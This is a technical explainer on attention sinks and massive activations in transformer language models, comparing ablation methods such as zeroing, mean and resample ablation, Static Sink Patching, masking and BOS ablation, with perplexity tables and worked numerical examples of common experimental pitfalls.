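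Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced this test in 2024. In LLaMA2-7B, they zeroed up to four massive activations per text, in the layer where these first appear. Perplexity became too large for the computer to represent, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. As a control, they zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop. They tested only two models, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and by default ran them without a BOS token.

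Owen and colleagues repeated the test on a much wider range of models in 2025, both with and without the BOS token. They measured perplexity on three collections of text, mostly in 4,096-token stretches. In the layer where the massive activations first appear, they set them either to zero or to average values computed from 100 samples of other text, with separate averages for the first position and for later ones. Both interventions covered every token with massive activations, which in some models included punctuation and other words.

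The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text with the BOS token present.

| Model | No intervention | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
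| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the activations to their means was harmless almost everywhere. The largest increase was about 7%, in Gemma-3-12B without a BOS token. The means are good substitutes because massive activations barely vary between texts. In LLaMA2-13B, for example, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation's standard deviation was only about 1% of its average magnitude.

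The effect of zeros ranged from none to total collapse. Of the 17 models with massive activations, six reached perplexities in the thousands or higher, and three reached perplexities between 100 and 175. For the other eight, perplexity rose by at most 11% on Wikipedia text. The damage can be larger on other text. Falcon-2-11B's perplexity rose by 20% on the PG-19 book collection, from 9.87 to 11.86.

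A model that guessed uniformly would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 33,000 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. The damaged model's perplexity of 26 million means it assigns extremely low probabilities to the correct tokens and does much worse than uniform guessing. Once a model is broken, its exact perplexity means little. Two results for LLaMA2-7B both indicate a broken model, although Sun, Chen and colleagues obtained infinity and Owen and colleagues obtained 8,977.

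In Mistral, zeroing a sink does far more harm than removing the token that carries it. The model still works without a BOS token because it forms its sink elsewhere, but zeroing its massive activations ruins its performance with or without the token. This is probably because the MLP that could have created massive activations at another token has already run by the time the experimenter zeroes the existing ones.

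### Which models collapse

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would degrade, only a weak pattern in how the massive activations develop across layers. Models tended to degrade more if the activations rose quickly in the first few layers, stayed nearly constant in the middle and fell quickly at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, which barely degrades, they rise in several steps. But Gemma-7B, which had the worst collapse, does not follow the usual pattern.

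Gradual growth might protect a model because later layers keep adding to the massive activations after the experimenter zeroes the early ones. This could explain why zeroing has almost no effect on Phi-2 and OPT, where the values build up over many layers. It can't be the whole explanation, since Oh and colleagues found a steady increase across layers in the Gemma-2 family too, and zeroing still raised Gemma-2-2B's perplexity from 8.05 to 102.

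Model family and size are also poor predictors of the damage. Gemma-2-9B is nearly unaffected, although the smaller Gemma-2-2B is badly damaged. In the Gemma 3 family, perplexity rose from 6.88 to 172 in the 4B model but by less than 5% in the 1B and 12B models. All six models that collapsed completely have gated MLPs, which multiply two projections of their input, but so do Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, which did not collapse completely.

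How a model responds to one intervention does not predict how it responds to another. Oh and colleagues found that the Gemma-2 family kept nearly all its accuracy when they zeroed the MLP input weights that produce the massive activations, and even when they zeroed all of that MLP's input weights. They suggest this is because Gemma-2 applies extra normalization to each block's output. Yet zeroing the massive activations themselves damaged Gemma-2-2B. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose tenfold when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, but only by about half when Xiao and colleagues deleted its initial tokens from the cache.

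Within a single model, which coordinates are zeroed matters more than how many. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, after zeroing 10% of the coordinates at the first position, chosen in three different ways. The score was 86.7 without any zeros and 87.5 when they zeroed the coordinates with the largest learned scales in the normalization. It fell to 57.5 when they chose coordinates at random and to 29.1 when they chose those of largest magnitude, about as low as when they zeroed all of them. A random choice probably lowers the score when it happens to include a massive coordinate.

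### Smaller changes in GPT-2

A less extreme change than zeroing can show how attention depends on a massive activation without breaking the model. In GPT-2 small, the largest activation at the BOS token is in coordinate 447 of the residual stream and reaches about 3,000. On a short test prompt, raising this coordinate by a small fixed step after normalization increased attention to the BOS token for 99.9% of the combinations of head and later position in layers 4 to 11. Lowering it had the opposite effect.

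This test isolates one coordinate only if the change comes after normalization. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean before rescaling, so an earlier change would shift all the other coordinates too. For the same reason, zeroing an activation of 3,000 in GPT-2's residual stream changes every number that the next block receives.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues capped the massive activation in Pythia 410M at progressively lower values. Sinks generally weakened as the cap decreased, but less regularly than in GPT-2.

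Nearly every head in GPT-2 responds to coordinate 447, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where zeroing the massive activations raised GPT-2's perplexity only from 30.42 to 30.57. GPT-2 may predict text well enough without a sink, or part of the sink may survive because GPT-2's keys include a bias. In the middle layers, the key at the BOS token is much shorter than other keys, so the bias has more influence on it. Perplexity alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but measuring attention to the first position after zeroing could.

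## Replacing the first position with a mean or with another prompt's activation

When Owen and colleagues set massive activations to their averages, perplexity barely changed. At the first position, this is expected if every prompt starts with the same BOS token, because mean and resample ablation then replace each activation, massive or not, with the value it already had, so their effect is exactly zero. This holds only under certain conditions, and a small mistake in computing the mean can spread the sink's activations over the whole prompt.

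### Why the replacement equals the original

Let x be the residual stream at the first position as it enters a layer. The attention block adds one term per head, and the MLP then adds its own output:

y = x + Σ W_O W_V norm(x), summing over heads

x_next = y + MLP(norm(y))

Here W_V turns the normalized vector into a head's value, and W_O maps that value back into the residual stream. The attention weight does not appear because the first position attends only to itself, with a weight of one. Some models add biases, but these are the same on every prompt.

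Nothing on the right-hand side comes from another position, so x_next depends only on x. In the first layer, x is the token's embedding, plus the first position's embedding in models like GPT-2. Therefore, at every layer, each activation at the first position is a fixed function of the token there.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, derive the same recursion and test it on eight prompts that start with the BOS token and then differ. In Llama-3.2-3B, the length of the vector at the first position grew from 1.13 at the input to about 594 a few layers later. At every layer they measured, the length was exactly the same for all eight prompts. Mistral-7B gave the same result. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, likewise observe that the BOS representation carries no information about the input. This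 holds unless the causal mask is changed, and their method changes it in one layer.

An activation at the first position has the same value on every prompt with the same BOS token, so its mean over those prompts is also that value. Replacing the activation with this mean, or with the activation from another of those prompts, therefore changes nothing. This holds for head outputs, MLP outputs, keys, values and single neurons, since all of them depend only on the input at that position. It also holds for denoising, because the clean and corrupted runs have the same activations at the first position.

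A sweep that patches every layer and position will therefore show a blank column at the BOS token. This column does not measure how much the model depends on that position. In LLaMA-2-7B, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from about 5 to 8,977, yet patching them from another prompt would have no effect.

The result does provide a good test of the code. If mean ablation at the first position alone changes the output by more than rounding error, something is wrong with the averages or the alignment. One possible cause is keeping the running total in float16. If an activation is 3,000 on every prompt, the total overflows to infinity at the 22nd prompt.

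Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, say a replacement can hurt a model by deleting information about the input or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. A fixed BOS token carries no information about the input, so by their definitions all the damage from zeroing it is spoofing. They therefore leave the first position untouched even in their zero ablations and treat it as a structural part of the architecture.

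The same contrast arises wherever a model relies on something constant, because mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Researchers compiled this model from a program, so they know exactly how it works. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling that connection therefore has no effect, but zeroing it destroys information the model needs.

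### When the replacement differs from the original

Without a BOS token, the first position holds the prompt's first word. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and one of their corrupted versions replaces "John" with "Alice". Without a BOS token, patching the first position between these prompts transfers a name that matters to the task and also replaces one attention sink with another.

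When a prompt begins with a name, replacing the first position's activation with one from another prompt should usually be harmless, since almost any token produces massive activations there. After the layer where these appear, normalization also leaves little trace of the name. An effect from patching in the earliest layers is therefore more likely to come from the name itself.

Some trace of the first token survives in Qwen2.5-3B. Ruscio and colleagues built 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and recorded the outputs of attention heads that attend strongly to it. In two heads in layer 5, the token's identity accounted for 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the output. But only the first token varied, so these percentages don't show whether the variation was large enough to matter.

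An unusual first word may be riskier. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS token of Llama-3.2-1B with a random uncommon token, the sink at the first position nearly vanished. That result is hard to reconcile with the sink score of 79.5% that Peng and colleagues measured in the same model without a BOS token, though the choice of first token may explain part of the difference. Before resampling from prompts with varied openings, an experimenter should check that each one has a sink.

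A model's quality does not reveal whether its developers used a BOS token. Peng and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with and without one and found little difference on standard benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, the pair trained for longer scored 59.13 and 59.03.

*All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, replaces the activation at a position with its average over prompts that have the same token at that position. This keeps the token and the typical effect of its context, but removes what is specific to the prompt. The first position has no earlier context, so the averaged activations are identical and the replacement equals the original, even when the prompts in the dataset begin with different words.

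Some experimenters corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, then restore clean activations one at a time to see which bring back the answer. In "Angela Merkel is the leader of", the subject comes first, so without a BOS token the noise also changes the first position. Restoring the clean activation there may improve the answer just by repairing the attention sink, which is unrelated to Merkel.

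In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise to a prompt's subject with replacing it with a similar subject. When they restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak effect two to five times as high as replacement did. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal operating conditions. Their evidence for this comes from a different task, in which they added noise to the second mention of a name in mid-sentence, so that evidence does not depend on the first position. On prompts that open with the subject, disturbing the attention sink could add to the problem.

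A BOS token in front of the subject protects the first position from noise, but noise has other drawbacks. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can sometimes recover the correct answer if the noise is slightly weaker than usual.

Left padding can misalign the BOS tokens of two prompts that differ in length. Suppose the prompt under test has 16 tokens, including BOS, and the prompt that supplies the replacements has 14. Left padding puts two filler tokens in front of the shorter prompt and moves its BOS token to position 2. If the experimenter copies activations by index, a filler activation overwrites the sink at position 0, and the BOS activation overwrites the activation of an ordinary word at position 2.

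Averages over a padded batch have a similar problem. If only a quarter of the prompts have their BOS token at position zero, an activation of 3,000 contributes only 750 to the average there. This may do little harm, since 750 still dominates the vector and normalization rescales it. But the averages for later positions wrongly include the BOS activations of shorter prompts.

Li and Janson also pad shorter prompts on the left when resampling, but they start every prompt with a padding token, so position zero still matches. If the prompts cannot all have the same length, the experimenter can count positions from the BOS token and average only over prompts that have a real token at each position.

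### Means pooled over positions

The most damaging mistake is to average over positions as well as prompts. Passing one extra dimension to the call that computes the mean is enough to cause it.

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, and one coordinate of the residual stream is 3,000 at the first position, about what GPT-2 small reaches, and close to zero at the other 19. Its pooled mean is about 3,000/20 = 150. An experimenter who pastes the pooled mean into every position therefore sets the coordinate to about 150 at the 19 positions where it was close to zero.

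Normalization makes this worse. The table assumes that the activation has 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small, that the other coordinates have a typical size of 1, and that normalization rescales the activation to the standard length of √768, or about 27.7.

| Vector | Large coordinate before normalization | Large coordinate after | Typical other coordinate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 3,000 | 27.7 | 0.01 |
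| Ordinary position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled mean | 150 | 27.2 | 0.18 |

Normalization nearly removes the factor of 20 between 3,000 and 150, because the next block receives only the direction of the vector. The pooled mean is then almost the same as the sink's activation, so every position that receives it can act as a sink.

Experimenters more often average the output of a single component than the whole residual stream. The error is then worst in the MLP that writes the massive activations. Its pooled mean adds 150 to every position, so the first position becomes a weaker sink and 19 others become near copies of it. Token information at those positions also enters the next block at about a fifth of its usual strength. The MLP looks essential to any task the experimenter studies, as it does under zero ablation, but here the damage comes from too many sinks.

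The late block that cancels the massive activation has the opposite problem. It normally adds about −3,000 at the first position and little elsewhere. Replacing its output with the pooled mean adds −150 at every position, just before the model makes its predictions. The final normalization then shrinks the coordinates that carry the prediction at every ordinary position.

The error shrinks as prompts get longer. At 1,000 tokens, the pooled mean of the large coordinate is 3. In this example, the large coordinate is larger than the rest of the vector combined on prompts of up to about 108 tokens, a range that covers the prompts in most circuit experiments.

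There are several ways to avoid the problem.

| How the experimenter averages | Effect at the first position, with a fixed BOS token | Effect at other positions | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over all positions together | Weakens or distorts the sink | Adds part of the sink | Nothing |
| Separately at each position | None | Inserts the average for that position | Aligned prompts |
| Over all positions except the first, which stays untouched | None | Inserts an average ordinary token | Leaving out any other sinks too |
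| Separately for each token at each position | None | Keeps the token but not its specific context | Many examples of each token |

Circuit studies commonly average activations separately at each position. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which looks for arithmetic circuits, computes these means from problems outside its test set and applies each one at the matching position. The method needs enough prompts at every position. Li and Janson used 20,000 samples, but their prompts differed in length, so the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would have come from that prompt alone and revealed its content. They therefore pooled the positions beyond the end of the shortest prompt. Pooling these positions is safe because they don't include the first.

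Leaving the first position out of a pooled mean can be used with prompts of any length or structure. But LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break, and a mean that includes these is still distorted. The mean should be within the range of ordinary activations at every coordinate, which is easy to check.

The reverse mistake is to replace the first position's activation with an average over ordinary tokens. Ruscio and colleagues did this deliberately in Llama-3.2-3B, using the average of mid-sequence positions from the same prompt. They were measuring how strongly attention scores depend on a token's absolute position rather than on its distance from other tokens. Replacing the first position in one layer reduced their measure from 0.115 to 0.089, but replacing it in every layer raised it to 0.147. They attribute the rise to new variation between prompts at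 a position that is normally constant. But this explanation is uncertain because they had removed the causal mask for this test, so the first position could attend to the rest of the prompt even without the replacement.

### Training the replacement value

Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original model's. They find this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. The aim is to minimize spoofing, so that the remaining damage reflects the information the component carried.

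They tested single components of GPT-2 small on sentences like the "John and Mary" prompt, where the model must name the person who receives something. For the median component, substituting the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as substituting the mean, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as substituting zeros. Their zero ablation spared the first position, so a broken attention sink cannot explain why zeros did more damage, and zeros are a poor choice at ordinary positions too.

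With a fixed BOS token, there is no need to search for the best constant at the first position. The clean value reproduces the original predictions exactly when the experimenter ablates nothing else, so no constant can match them more closely. Li and Janson therefore fix the first position's constant at the clean value. If they had trained it along with the other constants, training could have adjusted it to compensate for damage elsewhere in the prompt.

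For circuit discovery, they trained one constant per component for all positions after the first. They initialized each constant with a mean over positions after 9, because early positions can behave unusually. On the same task, with circuits of 1,000 connections, the remaining error was 62% lower than with mean ablation, even though mean ablation used a separate value for each position. A single constant shared across positions can therefore work well as long as it isn't used at the first position.

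*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also starts from a mean over the task's prompts and trains the replacement for up to 1,000 steps. Training minimizes the model's loss on the task text rather than the distance from its original predictions. A constant trained this way at the first position could in principle give a lower loss than the clean activation, in which case the replacement would not be neutral.

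Li and Janson also used a trained constant instead of random noise to replace the token vectors of a sentence's subject in GPT-2 XL. This cut the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, while noise cut it to 12.3%. They then restored attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. The best group of layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. Groups centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The trained constant therefore made it clearer which layers matter.

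### Static Sink Patching

Replacing the first position's activations with their means does not show what other positions receive from it. To find out, 大橋 (Ohashi), 木谷 (Kiya) and colleagues at Tohoku University replaced the attention sink's contribution at the positions that receive it. They call this method Static Sink Patching in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈* (2026; roughly, "Interpreting attention sinks as bias terms").

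They split the output of an attention block at position i into three parts:

output(i) = sink(i) + others(i) + b

The first part comes from the first position, the second from all other positions, and b is the block's bias, if it has one. Written out over the heads, the sink's part is

sink(i) = Σ weight(i, 0) · W_O v, summing over heads

where v is the head's value vector at the first position. With a fixed BOS token, W_O v is the same on every prompt. Only the attention weights can vary.

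Before intervening, Ohashi and colleagues measured how constant the sink's part is in five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 texts of 512 tokens each. In most layers, its average length was 0.2 to 0.5 times that of the part from all other tokens combined, a large share for one token among 512. In many layers, a single direction accounted for more than 80% of the sink's part. Variation around the mean made up only about 1% to 10% of its total squared size, compared with close to 100% for other tokens.

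The last of these measurements is the most informative. The sink's part must have few directions because it can only combine one fixed vector per head, but the fact that its size also hardly varies is a finding about the attention weights. Fesser and colleagues prove that in the limiting case, where every token attends only to the sink, all tokens receive the same vector and the differences between them are unaffected.

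The intervention replaces the sink's part, sink(i), with its average over texts and positions in that layer. The control removes sink(i) without replacing it. The table shows the increase over each model's normal perplexity, measured on 100 new texts.

| Model | Normal perplexity | Constant, all layers | Deletion, all layers | Constant, first 30% of layers | Deletion, first 30% of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
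| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.94 | +0.16 | +2.38 | +0.06 | +1.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.00 | +0.28 | +1.75 | +0.28 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.44 | +7.31 | +4.94 | +6.19 | +4.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.25 | +2.31 | +1.31 | +1.69 | +1.13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.81 | +6.81 | +58.19 | +10.56 | +12.44 |

In Mistral and Llama-2, replacing what the sink adds with a constant works almost as well as leaving it unchanged, while deleting it is clearly worse. These models therefore use what the sink adds, but it doesn't have to vary with the text. This is good evidence that the sink acts as a bias in these models.

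Ohashi and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of their biases. Mistral and Llama-2 have no biases in their attention blocks, so the sink may have to supply one. In Pythia, the explicit bias could serve that purpose, so the sink could vary with the text. The results only partly fit this explanation. Qwen3 has no such biases either, yet the constant did more harm than deletion. And in Pythia, the constant avoided most of the damage from deletion, so much of what the sink adds there must be constant too.

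Another possible explanation is that both interventions disturbed the formation of the sink itself. This could have happened if the researchers also changed the first position's attention output in the early layers, which helps mark that position for the MLP that creates the massive activations. The published formula applies the substitution at every position, including the first. The first position attends only to itself, so the sink's contribution is its entire attention output, apart from any bias.

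This would fit the results for Qwen3, where the constant raised perplexity by 6.19 in the first 30% of layers but had no measurable effect in the middle 40% or the last 30%. Repeating the experiment with the first position exempt would show whether this is the cause. Until then, the middle layers give the cleaner comparison. In those layers, the constant raised perplexity by at most 0.19 in every model except Pythia, where the constant raised it by 1.38 and deletion raised it by 93.19.

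### Absorbing attention and adding a constant vector

The Tohoku intervention deleted the sink's contribution from every layer of Llama-2-7B, which raised the model's perplexity by 1.75. Xiao and colleagues dropped the initial tokens from the same model's cache, and perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,360. The two experiments used different texts, but that cannot account for such a large gap. The main difference is that the Tohoku intervention acts after the softmax.

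The head in the earlier example gives the sink 95.3% of its attention and spreads the other 4.7% over 20 tokens. Let v be the sink's value and u the weighted average of the other tokens' values.

| Intervention | Head's output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.953 v + 0.047 u |
| Replacing the sink's contribution with a constant c | c + 0.047 u |
| Deleting the sink's contribution after the softmax | 0.047 u |
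| Removing the first position before the softmax | u |

Deleting the sink after the softmax removes its vector but leaves the other tokens' attention weights unchanged. The sink still receives 95.3% of the attention but contributes nothing to the output. Deleting it before the softmax instead causes the twentyfold increase in the other tokens' contribution.

The sink absorbs a head's attention, which keeps the contribution of other tokens small, and adds a nearly constant vector to the head's output. The absorption depends on the sink's key, while the added vector depends on both its key and its value.

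*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out what happens when the sink's value is close to zero. The head's output is then (1 − a) · u, where a is the attention on the sink. The sink acts as a gate that scales the rest of the head's output, and the gate's setting is

1 − a = 1 / (1 + exp(s − L))

where s is the sink's score and L is the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over all other tokens. In the example, s is 6 and L is ln 20, or about 3, which gives 0.047 as expected. In such a head, deletion after the softmax should cost nothing, because there was no vector to lose, while removal before the softmax would force the gate fully open.

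The harm done by deletion after the softmax therefore roughly measures how much a model depends on the added vector. By this measure, Pythia depends on it heavily, and Mistral and Llama-2 moderately. The measure is rough because damage in one layer affects the next, and the harms from different layers are not additive. In Pythia, deletion in the middle layers alone did more harm than deletion in all layers.

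The added vector may also do more than shift every token by the same amount. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure a token's contribution by how far its weighted value points in the direction of the block's output:

contribution = attention weight × (‖value‖ / ‖output‖) × cos(angle between value and output)

A negative result means that the token opposes the output. One study found that the values of initial tokens tend to point away from those of other tokens, and concluded that the sink cancels part of what a head picks up through weak, scattered attention. On this account, the sink suppresses noise both by absorbing attention, which keeps the noise's weights small, and by adding a vector that subtracts from the noise that remains.

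Removing absorption alone is harder. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied models that process video, audio and text together. They zeroed the largest coordinate of the sink's key, which greatly reduced attention to the sink in all layers. Accuracy on DailyOmni, a set of questions about videos, fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7% to 37.8% in SALMONN2+.

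The intervention left the sink's value unchanged but reduced its attention weight. The sink's contribution is the product of the two, so it shrank as well. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the attention that the sink no longer absorbed and the smaller vector that it added to the output. An experimenter could separate these effects by suppressing the key and then adding the sink's usual vector back to the output, as in Static Sink Patching. Any remaining drop would come from the attention that the sink no longer absorbs.

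## Intervening on heads that attend to the first position

If every prompt starts with the same BOS token, the activations at the first position are always the same, but the attention it receives from later positions varies. A head may put 97% of its attention there on one prompt and 60% on another. Patching the first position would therefore change nothing, but patching the head's output at a later position changes how much the first position contributes to that output.

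At position i, a head adds this vector to the residual stream:

output(i) = weight(i, 0) · W_O v(0) + Σ weight(i, j) · W_O v(j), summing over j = 1, …, i

Here v(j) is the head's value at position j, and W_O v(0) is the same on every prompt. If an experimenter patches the head's output from prompt B into a run on prompt A, the sink's part changes by

(weight_B(i, 0) − weight_A(i, 0)) · W_O v(0)

The sink's part can therefore carry information about the prompt even though the first position contains none.

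### A four-token example

Suppose the prompt is a BOS token followed by "Ada Lovelace Ada", with one token per name. The head is an induction head, which attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. At the last position, the current token is "Ada", and the token after the earlier "Ada" is "Lovelace". The exponentials of the head's four scores are 12, 1, 6 and 1, which add up to 20, so the attention weights are 0.60, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05.

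For simplicity, we treat each token's W_O v as a single number: 1 for BOS, 2 for each "Ada" and 10 for "Lovelace". The head's output is then 0.60 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.80.

On "Ada Lovelace Bob", no token repeats and the head is idle. It gives BOS a weight of 0.97 and each of the other tokens a weight of 0.01. If "Bob" also has a value of 2, the output is 1.11. The table shows what each intervention does to the head on the first prompt.

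| Intervention | BOS | Ada | Lovelace | Ada | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.80 |
| Zeroing the output | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Replacing the output with a mean | – | – | – | – | 1.38 |
| Patching the output from "Ada Lovelace Bob" | – | – | – | – | 1.11 |
| Masking "Lovelace" before the softmax | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.14 |
| Zeroing the weight on "Lovelace" after the softmax | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
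| BOS ablation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Masking the first position before the softmax | 0 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 8.00 |

**Replacing the output.** Switching the head off means returning its output to the idle value of 1.11. Zeroing does more than that, because it also removes the vector that the head adds when idle. Patching from a prompt without repetition gives exactly the idle value. The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. In the table, one prompt in ten is assumed to contain a repetition. If they all did, the mean would be about 3.80 and the ablation would change almost nothing.

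**Masking before the softmax.** The experimenter sets the scores of chosen tokens to −∞. Those tokens get no weight, and the others share what they had in proportion to their own weights:

new weight(i, j) = weight(i, j) / (1 − m)

where m is the total weight that the masked tokens had. Masking "Lovelace" frees a weight of 0.30 and multiplies the other weights by 1/0.7, or 1.43. BOS already had most of the remaining attention, so it receives 0.26 of the 0.30, and the head ends up nearly idle.

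A head that attends little to the sink reacts differently. If the original weights were 0.02, 0.08, 0.80 and 0.10, masking "Lovelace" would multiply the remaining weights by five. The two occurrences of "Ada" would then receive 90% of the attention, and the head would copy the wrong name instead of switching off.

**Zeroing the weight on "Lovelace" after the softmax** leaves the other weights unchanged, so they sum to 0.70 instead of the usual 1. The output falls by exactly 3.0, the contribution of "Lovelace", so this is the most direct way to measure what one token contributes. Dividing the remaining weights by 0.70 gives the same result as masking "Lovelace" before the softmax.

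**BOS ablation** sets the head's attention weight on the first position to one and all other weights to zero. The head then outputs W_O v(0) at every position, as it would if it were completely idle. If the sink's value vector v(0) is close to zero, this is nearly the same as zeroing the output. Otherwise, it preserves the constant vector that the sink supplies. Nothing changes at the first position, which already attends only to itself.

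BOS ablation works only if the first position is the head's sink. In Mistral-7B without a BOS token, for example, the massive activations are at the first full stop, so the ablation would make the head copy an ordinary word to every position. In any model without a BOS token, the first position also still encodes which word is there during the first few layers.

Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Changing one head's attention weights affects only that head, but zeroing a key or value affects every head in the group.

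### Masking chosen tokens and whole heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, compared masking with ablating whole heads. They gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled examples and asked it whether a new sequence of letters followed a pattern such as A B A B. In the 1% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour, they either replaced the heads' outputs with means or masked only the tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one.

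Mean-ablating these heads lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, and masking lowered it to 65.3%. Guessing would give 50%, and mean-ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 85.9%. The drop from masking was about four fifths of the drop from mean ablation, so most of what these heads contribute to this task comes from the tokens they look up.

The share was lower on a task where the model had to sort pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Ablating 3% of the heads reduced accuracy on this task from 99.4% to 69.4%, but masking reduced it only to 82.2%. The heads may do something else that helps on this task, or the mask may have missed some of the tokens they use.

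Setting all of a head's attention scores to −∞ does not reliably remove the head. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes a zero ablation that sets an ablated head's attention scores to −∞ and a mean ablation that sets them to their mean value. If every score is −∞, the softmax divides zero by zero. Depending on the software, the result may be zeros, NaN or, if a large negative number stands in for −∞, equal attention to all tokens.

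Setting every score to the same mean also produces even attention. In the four-token example, this gives an output of 3.75, almost the same as the intact head's 3.80. On a 500-token prompt, it would cut the sink's weight to 0.2%. Replacing the scores is different from zeroing or averaging the head's output, so a paper that reports a "zero" or "mean" ablation of attention heads needs to specify what it replaced.

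### Masking the first position itself

Masking the first position raises the example head's output from 3.80 to 8.00, because "Lovelace" now gets 75% of the attention. For this head and prompt, removing the sink might look like an improvement.

When the head is idle, as on "Ada Lovelace Bob", masking BOS raises each of the other weights from 0.01 to 0.33 and the output from 1.11 to 4.67. That output is larger than the intact head produces for an actual repetition, so later layers receive a strong but meaningless signal. If this happens in many heads at once, the model can collapse, as it does when an experimenter zeroes the sink.

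If the experimenter instead zeroes the sink's weight after the softmax, the output is 3.20 on the prompt with the repetition and 0.14 on the other, so the head still distinguishes the two prompts.

An experimenter who masks attention to the first position must still let that position attend to itself. Otherwise its softmax has no unmasked entries and returns NaN, which spreads to every later position in the following layers.

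### BOS ablation of induction heads in GPT-2 Small

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used BOS ablation to test whether induction heads drive entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. These last-layer neurons change how confident the model is, with little effect on which token it ranks first. One of them, neuron 2378, becomes more active on repeated text and makes the model less confident, which limits the damage when the model wrongly expects a repetition. The researchers made repeated text by taking 100 tokens of web text and appending a copy.

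They picked the three heads with the strongest induction behaviour, L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9 (L5H1 is head 1 in layer 5), and ablated them by forcing them to attend only to BOS. Ablating L5H1 alone cut the neuron's average activation on the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Ablating either of the other two alone made little difference, but ablating all three brought the activation close to its level on the first copy.

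The researchers chose six control heads in layers 5 and 6 that showed little induction behaviour but, like the induction heads, gave BOS more than 60% of their attention on average. Ablating up to three of these at a time had little effect on the neuron. Matching the heads on BOS attention matters because BOS ablation barely changes a head that already attends almost entirely to BOS. Without this match, the induction heads might have stood out only because the ablation changed them more.

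The match is imperfect, though, because the researchers measured average attention to BOS on ordinary web text, and induction heads attend to other tokens when the text repeats. BOS ablation therefore probably changed the induction heads more than the controls on the second copy. Measuring each head's attention to BOS on the repeated text would show how large the difference was.

Stolfo and colleagues also replaced L5H1's output with its mean over the second copy. This lowered the neuron's activation only from about 9 to about 8, compared with about 4 under BOS ablation. The mean keeps whatever the head outputs on repeated text in general and removes only what depends on the particular tokens, whereas BOS ablation removes both. Comparing the two results suggests that the neuron responds mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, which neither ablation alone would have shown.

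Averaging over positions can hide an effect of BOS ablation. For neuron 2870, ablating L5H1 lowered the activation on the first few repeated tokens and raised it on the rest. Plotting the effect at each position, or ablating the head at one position at a time, can avoid this problem.

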